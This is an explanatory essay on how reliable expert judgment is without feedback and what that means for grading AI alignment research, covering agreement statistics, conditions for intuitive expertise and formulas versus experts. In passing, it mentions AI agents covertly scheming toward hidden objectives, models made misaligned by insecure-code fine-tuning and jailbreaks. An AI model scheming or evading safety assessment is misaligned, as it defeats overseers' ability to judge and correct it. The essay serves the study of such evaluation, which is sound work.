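# Expert judgment without feedback, and what it implies for grading AI research

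## What grading AI research involves and how graders are measured

Grading AI research means judging how good a piece of work is, or how good it will turn out to be. Conference reviewers grade papers, funders and research managers grade proposals, and safety teams grade the evidence that a new system is fit to release. Nearly all of them rely on expert opinion. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, experts often never learn whether they were right, because no experiment, proof or later event settles the question.

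In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded research proposals written by an AI model. Two of them disagreed about the same three proposals, which gives an idea of how difficult grading is. Both ranked proposal B last, but one put A first and the other put C first. Proposal A would check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, leave detectable traces. The first researcher preferred it because it was the simple, foundational step. The second thought A lacked novelty and did little more than carry out the prompt, while C had some support in earlier findings that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking it over, they kept their rankings, although the first researcher softened enough to give A and C the same score, 3 out of 5.

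Haste may explain part of the split. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every fifteen proposals, or about ten minutes each. But more time would not have produced an answer, because the study had no test of a proposal's worth apart from researchers' preferences. Even with results from both projects, the two readers would still have to decide how much a foundational first step is worth compared with a more novel idea.

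### What people grade

In the familiar case of paper review, a reviewer reads finished work and scores its soundness and overall merit. Someone grading a proposal has to forecast, because the experiments haven't been run yet. The researchers in the jailbreak case gave each proposal three scores from 1 to 5, one for the problem and research question, one for the approach and one for the whole. An overall score of 1 meant roughly what a typical language model would produce, and a 5 meant work comparable to that of a full-time safety researcher.

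People also grade individual arguments. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, describes a collection of positions, critiques of those positions and expert ratings of the critiques. The dataset's designers chose this format because they think an argument is easier to judge in context than the conclusion it bears on.

The highest-stakes item to grade is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate an overall safety assessment. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so researchers measure alignment proxies, which are stand-ins such as honesty tests. They then judge how strong the results are as evidence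 about the property they care about. The grader must check that judgment and whether the separate pieces of evidence share a weakness.

Any of these may have been written by a person or an AI system, and graders cannot always tell which. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from forty and lightly edited, in a real selection round for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. The selectors ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74, and did not recognise either as AI-written. The experimenters themselves say that two proposals are only anecdotal evidence. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a much larger comparison. In its blind expert review, AI-written proposals trailed human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. This should worry a hurried grader, because presentation is the easier of the two to see on a quick reading.

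### Domains without an agreed test

The difficulty is older than AI safety. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first, which matters most for grading, is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Finding a proof in formal logic meets this condition because a program can check each step. Designing a house doesn't, because the architect begins with no definite test of a good design, and even a careful model fails to predict that the doors will stick or that the walls will let noise through.

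Chess falls somewhere between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A best move exists in principle but can't be computed in practice, so a chess program maximises an approximate measure of how good a position is, which is not the same as winning. Alignment proxies relate to alignment in much the same way. Simon saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem, and thought that how well structured a problem is depends partly on the power of whoever is solving it. By that reasoning, a question can become better structured when someone invents a test for it.

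Researchers who build tutoring software later extended the idea of an ill-defined problem to whole domains. They call a domain ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are missing, vague or unworkable, so that the solver has to recast the problem before solving it. Missing criteria matter most for grading, so here an ill-defined domain means a field in which experts lack an agreed test for whether an answer is correct.

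Nye, Boyce and Sottilare point out in *Defining the Ill-Defined* that nearly every domain mixes well-defined tasks with ill-defined ones, and they separate several causes of expert disagreement. Sometimes goals are subjective, so one expert can call an event a triumph while another calls it a failure. Sometimes goals are underspecified. One programmer may prefer short code and another thorough documentation, but they might agree if someone told them which aim came first. And sometimes experts agree about what they want but cannot observe it. The two readers of the jailbreak proposals may have disagreed mainly because their goal was underspecified. A rubric that fixed the weight of novelty might have led them to agree, though it would not have shown that the weight was correct.

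People can judge well without a written test. It is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, for example, yet people easily recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues call all tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy", but they worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically flawed.

### Three kinds of alignment research

The amount of outside help a grader can expect varies widely across alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts this research by how people can check it, as part of a longer argument about handing the work to AI systems.

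Some of it involves improving a metric, which he calls "number go up". For example, a team might reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks, or raise its score on an honesty test. The grader can read off the number, but it is usually harder to judge whether that number tracks alignment.

A good deal of other AI research resembles ordinary empirical science. Carlsmith cites, as one example, the finding that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned in other ways too. A grader of such work asks whether the experiment was good, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what that interpretation predicts. The answers are opinions, but new experiments can provide evidence against them, and AI models are unusually easy to experiment on.

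Neither experiments nor formal proof can check conceptual alignment research at the time someone has to evaluate it. This research includes threat models, attempts to define agency, overall safety strategies and early proposals for supervising AI systems through debate. People evaluate this work by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith grants that thinking gives some signal, but he considers people's record with this method weak, citing stubborn disagreements in philosophy, politics and speculation about the future.

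He classifies research by how it can be checked, not by how much conceptual thought it took. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test it using predictions and mathematics, so it is not conceptual research in his sense. Work can also change category. Discussions of deceptive AI began as pure argument and became partly testable once models were capable enough.

Some readers of the essay objected that ordinary science also relies on conceptual judgment, since someone has to notice that an instrument is not measuring what everyone assumes. Carlsmith answered that an experiment can usually test such a suspicion once someone has voiced it. That seems right, but it helps less with suspicions nobody voices, and a grader who wants to know what a paper has left out has no experiment to run. Proposals for empirical studies raise a similar problem, because their experiments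 have not been run at the time of grading and the grader can only reason about them.

### Reliability, validity, noise and bias

Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is how well judgments match the criterion, which is the later outcome or known answer used to score them. If two reviewers rank ten papers in the same order, their rankings are reliable. Suppose the criterion is whether other laboratories can reproduce the results. The rankings are also valid if the reproducible papers turn out to be the ones near the top.

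Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same item, as when three readers give one proposal a 2, a 3 and a 5. Some of it comes from simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify 129 disagreements between their researchers by main cause, and it attributed 17 percent to one reader misreading the proposal. Bias is error that judges share. If all three readers add a point because the prose is fluent, their average is a point too high, and adding more readers with the same bias would not lower it.

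The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which judges give the same answer. It flatters judges whenever one answer is common. Take two reviewers who each accept 10 papers out of 100. If they chose at random, they would both accept about 1 paper and both reject about 81, and so would agree on 82 percent. Suppose they in fact agree on 86. Kappa, a statistic for judgments that sort items into categories, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

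kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, much lower than the raw agreement of 86 percent. A similar gap occurred in practice in *Psychometric evaluation of the Work Readiness Questionnaire in schizophrenia*, where raters judging whether patients were ready for work agreed in more than 70 percent of cases at their first session, but with a kappa of only 0.32. According to the same study, kappa may be too strict because it corrects for guessing, which trained raters are not supposed to do.

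Chance also matters when a comparison ends in a draw. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three annotators compared proposals from a trained model with proposals derived from published papers. By majority vote, the model's proposals won 25 times, lost 25 times and tied 10 times. All three annotators agreed in only 5 to 12 percent of cases, and three people picking at random among "better", "worse" and "equal" would agree about 11 percent of the time. The even split could therefore come from noise or from equal quality.

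For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the judges:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance among judges of the same item)

If average scores differ between proposals with a variance of 1, and judges' scores for any one proposal have a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 1/5, or 0.2. If the same judges grade a more mixed set of proposals, with a variance of 4 between them, the correlation rises to 4/8, or 0.5, though the judges are no better. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* describes this as a potential flaw in the measure, since a study with an unusually varied sample makes an instrument look better than it will be in use. A less varied sample lowers the correlation.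 The proposals in the jailbreak case had passed through several rounds of automatic selection before any researcher saw them, which probably narrowed the differences in quality and made agreement harder to reach.

Judges' scores can also move together without matching. If one judge gives three papers 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their scores are perfectly correlated but they never agree on one. This is harmless if a committee only needs a ranking, but a committee that funds everything above 3.5 would fund one paper using the first judge's scores and two using the second's.

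### What agreement implies about accuracy

Measuring reliability takes only a second judge, while measuring validity takes a criterion. In an ill-defined domain, reliability is therefore often all that anyone can measure. It does set a ceiling. Let r be the correlation between two judges from a large pool of interchangeable judges, and v the correlation of a single judge with the criterion. Then validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability:

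v ≤ √r

The bound follows from averaging many judges' scores. The mean score of n judges correlates with the criterion at v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)). As n grows, this correlation approaches v/√r, and since no correlation can exceed 1, v cannot exceed √r.

Averaging raises the ceiling, because private errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, gives the reliability R of the mean of n judges:

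R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose two reviews of the same paper correlate at 0.2. The validity of one review is then at most √0.2, or about 0.45. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three reviews a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, so its validity is at most about 0.65. Each added review raises reliability by less than the one before, and reaching 0.8 would take 16 reviews (3.2/4). Editors will rarely find that many qualified reviewers for a paper.

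All this concerns the highest validity judges could reach. Their actual validity can be far lower if they share an error. As an extreme example, if every judge scored proposals by the length of the reference list, they would agree perfectly, but their scores would have zero validity if length were unrelated to quality.

A milder case is more realistic and harder to notice. Suppose 5 percent of the variance in each judge's scores comes from real quality, 15 percent from a liking for polished prose that all judges share and that is unrelated to quality, and 80 percent from noise unique to that judge. Two judges' scores still correlate at 0.2, because they share 20 percent of their variance, and anyone who looked only at the scores would see exactly what the editor saw.

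| Reviews averaged | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Validity with the shared liking for polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Adding reviewers raises validity in both cases, but when reviewers share a liking for polish, validity never passes 0.5, however many there are. AI systems may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues note that research agents share weights, training processes and data, so their mistakes tend to coincide. The same is presumably true of AI graders, so ten verdicts from copies of one model may carry little more information than one.

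Baig and colleagues openly accept a version of this risk. They write that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, and that they look for cases in which humans agree because humans often disagree. Selecting for agreement removes a lot of noise, but it doesn't remove any error the researchers share. Only an outside criterion, of the kind that gives a judge feedback, could reveal that error.

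## The conditions under which experience makes judgment accurate

A judge can learn from feedback only if there is something to learn. The best-known account of when experience produces good judgment is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied professionals who rely on intuition and do well. They report that after several years of discussion they agreed on most questions. To tell whether a professional has real intuitive skill or only feels skilled, they advise looking at the task and at how the person learned it.

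### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein follow Herbert Simon in defining intuition as nothing more than recognition. Something in the situation calls up a memory, which supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog this way, without being able to say what distinguishes it from a cat.

Experiments on chess support the idea. Larrick and Feiler (2015) recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* that chess masters who glance at a position from a real game recall it more accurately than novices, but lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The masters have learned a huge number of patterns that occur in play, and their memory is otherwise ordinary.

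Klein found something similar in the commanders of firefighting companies. Most considered only one option, though he and his colleagues had expected time pressure to limit them to comparing two. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, calls this recognition-primed decision making. The commander recognises a type of fire, intuitively thinks of a typical response, and then deliberately checks it by imagining carrying it out. If the plan seems to work, the commander acts on it. If not, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible plan.

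The research on nurses in neonatal intensive care comes closer to measuring accuracy, because a blood test can show whether a nurse was right. Some of these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. The case is impressive, but interviews about remembered infants can't establish how often nurses suspected an infection in a healthy one.

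### A valid environment and the chance to learn it

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for skilled intuition. One is a high-validity environment, in which observable cues are stably related to what happens later. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses. Public information probably gives no useful sign of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it. Kahneman and Klein say stock-picking and long-term political forecasting have close to zero validity, so even decades of experience would not help.

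The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed depends on the task. Children need few examples to learn to tell dogs from cats, while one estimate for becoming a chess master is 10,000 hours. Talent matters too, since many dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Air pressure, wind and weather elsewhere are good cues to tomorrow's rain, and forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, every day for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained 90 percent of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90 percent. In most research on confidence, people who say they are 90 percent sure are right about 70 percent of the time.

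A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they are skilled at finding bets that pay off on average. Similarly, a reviewer who gave a high score to a project that later failed may have judged it well. One outcome is weak evidence of how good the judgment was, so reviewers need to see many outcomes to learn to grade uncertain projects.

It can be hard to find out whether an environment is valid. Kahneman and Klein conclude that political forecasting is impossible partly because experts consistently fail at it. They may be right about politics, but as a general method this would be circular, because we would infer low validity from expert failure and then use low validity to explain that failure. Larrick and Feiler describe a more independent measure, which is how well all the available cues together predict the outcome. This measure requires a criterion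 against which to check the predictions. If a statistical model predicts well from cues that experts also had, the environment was valid and the experts missed something. A model's failure is weaker evidence of low validity, because its designer may have left out the cues that matter.

### Why confidence and reputation are poor guides

People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it reflects skill or is a guess. Kahneman learned this in the Israel Defense Forces in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he remained just as confident about each new case. He later called this the illusion of validity.

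Kahneman and Klein attribute such confidence to the consistency of the available information, which has little to do with its quality. Weak, repetitive evidence can therefore be very convincing. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77 percent of the jurors correctly. They seldom did, and they were highly overconfident and less accurate than the equation.

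Reputation has a similar weakness. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their peers. This works fairly well in firefighting, because colleagues can see and compare how far fires spread under different commanders. Where colleagues never see outcomes, a reputation for good judgment may reflect little more than agreement. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but has no success predicting anything.

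### Tasks that suit experts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why two groups of researchers held such different opinions of experts. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found serious errors. Cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable, and found great competence. Shanteau thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied.

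He found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, performed well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. He then looked for features of the tasks that separated the two groups.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
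| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| feedback is available | it is not |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| they can split the problem into parts | they cannot |
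| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Expecting errors can be an advantage because it gives people more reason to record and study them. Most of the other features affect either how predictable the outcome is or how easily someone can learn to predict it, so they fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The list can't show which features matter most, because they tend to occur together.

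*The moderating effects of problem characteristics* hypothesizes that experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems, presumably because novices can also handle the most structured ones and nobody does well on the least structured ones. In its controlled experiment on a moderately ill-structured problem, experts used fewer pieces of information than novices but chose more informative ones. Their judgments were more accurate and agreed more with one another. They were also more confident, with some justification in this case.

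### Fractionated expertise

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is normal among professionals. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail.

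Two tasks can look almost identical and still differ in how well people can learn them from experience. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company's shares are worth from its earnings and those of comparable firms. Predicting how the share price will change is harder to learn, because the price already reflects what other competent analysts know. The analyst uses much the same knowledge for both tasks, so success at valuation can easily feel like evidence of skill at predicting price changes.

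Kahneman worries most about professionals who carry their confidence from judgments they have learned to make well over to ones they haven't. They often get ample feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein has more faith in experts' sense of their own limits. He notes that engineers and weather forecasters often refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and that good physicians notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. These examples come from professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so they are weak evidence that experts in fields with neither know their limits.

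### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth classified learning environments by the feedback they provide. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) explains that people in a kind environment receive accurate and timely feedback. When feedback is missing or misleading, the environment is wicked, and people can become confident in judgments that are quite wrong.

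Hogarth's best-known example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, so more practice would have made him more confident without improving his judgment.

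Feedback can also mislead when it is accurate but incomplete. A shop manager who has stock left at the end of the month knows exactly what demand was, but one who sells out knows only that demand was higher than the stock and has to guess by how much. Larrick and Feiler report experiments in which people who received this kind of feedback came to underestimate average demand, even when they were trained in the basic principles and paid for accuracy.

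### Selective feedback

People who hire, fund or publish also get incomplete feedback, because they usually see outcomes only for the cases they accepted. In *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) used a formal model to study how people can gain and keep confidence in poor judgment under such conditions.

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals and cannot tell good ones from bad. Half of the projects would succeed without its money, and a grant raises any project's chance of success to 70 percent. The funder supports 100 projects, and about 70 succeed. The grants produced the roughly 20 extra successes, and choosing projects by lot would have worked equally well. But the staff know that only half of such projects normally succeed, so they conclude that they choose well.

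Following up the rejected proposals would make matters worse. About 50 of those 100 projects would succeed without a grant, so the staff would see 70 percent of their choices succeed and 50 percent of the rest. To measure their skill, they would have to fund some proposals they wanted to reject and compare those with the ones they wanted to fund.

The same arithmetic can hide judgment that is worse than chance. In the table, a grant always raises a project's chance of success by 20 percentage points, and half of the 200 projects would succeed without one. Without grants, 60 percent of the skilled funder's choices would have succeeded, compared with 40 percent of the misguided funder's.

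| Funder | Chosen projects, funded | Rejected projects, unfunded | Rejected projects, if funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| No skill | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Misguided | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Even the misguided funder sees its grants succeed at a rate above the usual 50 percent. It could discover that its rejects were better only by comparing chosen and rejected projects that all received grants. It would need a fair number of them, because with 50 projects in each group, a 20-point gap in success rates is about 2.2 standard errors, barely enough to rule out luck by the usual standard.

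Such an experiment costs money if the funder's judgment is good, so the funder has a reason not to run it. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he takes this as proof. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, at the risk of losing tips.

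Einhorn and Hogarth add that people tend to remember how often something happened and to neglect how often it didn't. A funder with a long list of successful grants may therefore feel skilled without calculating their success rate or comparing it with anything.

### Learning without personal feedback

People can learn from others' experience as well as their own. Medical students begin with knowledge that others gathered from thousands of studies, and then practise on patients while experienced doctors correct them. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and it means a person with little feedback of their own may still judge well. But someone needs to have tested the shared knowledge. For centuries doctors taught each other that bloodletting was an effective treatment, and each new generation learned the error as part of its training.

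Explicit reasoning is another way to reach accurate judgments without feedback, since Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects a bill of around $100 but is told $2,376.53 because the clerk has misplaced a decimal point. The shopper's intuition is approximate but good enough to expose the mistake. Correct arithmetic would give the exact bill, and the shopper could trust it without years of practice at guessing totals. A grader can check a proof or a statistical calculation in much the same way. But sometimes a grader has to decide how much weight a consideration deserves, and no accepted method exists for doing so. Careful thought may help, but the weighing is still a judgment on which the grader may never have had feedback.

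### How well researchers have tested the conditions

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from comparing occupations after researchers already knew which experts did well. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, again review task characteristics to explain why experts do better in some occupations than in others. These comparisons are informative, but occupations differ in many ways besides validity and feedback. The experiments on shop stock test one part of the theory more cleanly, because they show incomplete feedback producing a predictable error.

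If experience helps only where there are regularities to learn, practice should matter more in predictable activities. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), the closest thing to a large test of this, combined 88 studies of how practice relates to performance and found that it did. In the figures as first published, differences in practice accounted for 24 percent of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. The share was under 1 percent in the professions, though that estimate rests on only 321 people.

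The pattern fits the theory, but the test is indirect. Macnamara and colleagues rated an activity as predictable if the situation could change little while a person acted and the range of possible actions was small, which is different from having cues that predict outcomes. They also measured hours of practice, not the quality of feedback, and the result depended on how researchers had counted the hours. Practice explained 20 percent of the variation in studies based on interviews about people's past, but only 5 percent in those based on logs. A fuller test would vary the validity of the cues and the quality of the feedback separately, and follow people long enough to see who became skilled.

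### Questions to ask about a judging task

The two conditions and the ways feedback can fail suggest questions to ask about any judging task. These questions apply to one task at a time, not to a whole profession, because professionals can be expert at some of their tasks and not at others.

1. What exactly is the person judging or predicting? "Is this good research?" may cover several tasks, each needing a different skill.
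2. Is there a criterion that could prove the judgment wrong?
3. Do cues available at the time of judgment predict that criterion, and has anyone checked this other than by asking the experts?
4. How soon does the judge learn the outcome, and how clear is it?
5. Does the judge also learn what happened to the cases they rejected?
6. Can the judgment change the outcome, as a grant can help a project succeed?
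7. How many cases with feedback has the judge seen, and how closely did they resemble the present one?
8. If the judge has had little feedback, did someone else test the knowledge or method they rely on?
9. What evidence of skill remains after setting aside confidence, reputation and agreement with colleagues?

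## Experts compared with simple formulas

Comparing an expert's judgment with a formula that uses the same facts can show what the judgment adds. Psychologists call a prediction actuarial, or mechanical, when it comes from a fixed formula or table that gives the same answer whoever applies it. In a clinical, or holistic, judgment, a person weighs the facts case by case. The term "clinical" is used because this research began in clinical psychology, but it also covers admissions committees, loan officers and people who assess job applicants.

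### Seven decades of comparisons

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the debate with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He found about 20 studies that compared expert judgment with a formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. In every one, the formula predicted at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), which Meehl wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reported the same result in virtually all of the nearly 100 studies done by then.

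Grove and Meehl (1996) reported a larger count in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert, and 64 showed roughly equal accuracy. William Grove and other colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average.

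*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. It drew 92 comparisons of practitioners with formulas from 67 studies published over 56 years. In the 48 comparisons that met its strictest standards, the formulas were 13 percent more accurate.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of predictions about workers and students. It measured accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome.

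| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though in one of them only by 0.70 to 0.69. The exception was a group of 38 students, for whom faculty predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with results, compared with 0.54 for the formula. A formula can look more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same people they used to set its weights. When Kuncel and colleagues made their strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but experts did not predict any of the five better than the formula did.

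The gap between experts and formulas in predicting job performance is large enough to matter in practice. Kuncel and colleagues consider an employer who hires three applicants in ten. Good selection raises the share of acceptable hires, and they estimate that relying on expert judgment loses about a quarter of that improvement. In many other comparisons the two methods tied, and the main reasons to use a formula in those cases are that it is cheaper and easier to check.

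### How judges lose accuracy

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, separates the ways combining can go wrong. Brunswik pictured a judge looking at an uncertain outcome through a lens made of cues. An admissions committee, for example, might use applicants' test scores, grades and the quality of their college as cues to predict how well they will do.

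A researcher who knows the outcomes can fit two linear formulas to these cues. One predicts how the students really did. The other predicts the committee's judgments, and so describes its policy, meaning the weight it gives each cue on average. The lens model equation, here as it appears in Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, relates the two formulas to the committee's accuracy:

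accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula's predictions of them.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the formula that describes the judge's policy.
- G is the judge's knowledge, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the judge's policy ranks cases exactly as the best formula does.
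- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual policy in the right direction.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A formula that copies the judge's policy is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The best linear formula would reach 0.70. The judge therefore loses about 0.13 in accuracy through inconsistency and 0.07 through imperfect weights.

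A careful judge can have a low Rs. The committee might ignore good grades whenever a test score is very low, and a linear formula would miss that rule even if the committee followed it every time. If the rule were sound, C would be positive. But in this example, C would have to exceed about 0.29 for the judge to do better than a linear copy of their own policy. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, based on Karelaia and Hogarth's (2008) *Determinants of linear judgment*, which analysed 249 task environments.

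### Formulas copied from judges

A linear formula fitted to an expert's judgments can outperform the expert, even though it contains no knowledge that the expert lacks. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) works out when this happens and tests those conditions on 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formula keeps how a clinician judges on average but removes the inconsistency from case to case. It also loses any insight that a linear formula can't express, and Goldberg's clinicians had some. The formula is therefore more accurate than the clinician only if removing the inconsistency improves accuracy by more than losing the insight reduces it.

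Kaufmann and Wittmann gathered 35 studies with 52 judging tasks, leaving out studies that gave judges feedback. The copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The average gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, but only 0.03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. The gain of 0.13 in the worked example is therefore closer to the average for novices.

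Formulas that copied weather forecasters' judgments did not outperform the forecasters. On four tasks of predicting temperature and rain, the copies of two students and two experts did exactly as well as the forecasters, and on hail, the copies of seven meteorologists did slightly worse. Forecasters get prompt feedback, which may be why their judgments had so little inconsistency for the formulas to remove.

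### Equal weights

Improper linear models are formulas whose weights do not come from a statistical fit. Someone may choose the weights by intuition, make them all equal or draw them at random. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of an admissions committee whose ratings correlated 0.19 with how faculty later rated the students. By Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a formula that copied the committee's policy would have reached about 0.25. Adding up test scores, grades and college selectivity with equal weights gave 0.48. Equal weights also did better than weights fitted to half of the students and then tested on the rest.

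Suppose two uncorrelated cues, measured on the same scale, both predict success, and one deserves twice the weight of the other. A formula that weights them equally still correlates 0.95 with the ideal formula. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so with few cases they can easily end up further from the ideal than equal weights.

Getting the direction of a cue wrong reduces accuracy far more than getting its weight wrong. If the second cue actually predicts failure, the equal-weight formula correlates only 0.32 with the ideal one. Building such a formula takes little skill at weighting, but the builder has to know which cues matter and whether each one predicts success or failure. In admissions this was easy, because nobody doubted that better grades were a good sign.

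### Whether experience and confidence help

Practice seems to do little to close the gap between experts and formulas. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians' judgments about mental health and psychological questions. Clinicians with more education or clinical experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 53 percent of the time. Research from 1997 to 2010, on another 6,685 clinicians, found almost the same difference, 0.16 standard deviations.

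Spengler and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in accuracy of almost 13 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in the same project, give the same percentage for the advantage of formulas over clinicians. If the two percentages are on the same scale, that advantage is also modest.

These studies mostly compared people who already had some training, so they may not measure what beginners learn. One of the largest effects in the set, 1.71 standard deviations, came from comparing people with no clinical experience to people with a lot. It is only one study, but it suggests that clinicians may learn a lot early on and then improve slowly, as one would expect if they seldom find out whether they were right.

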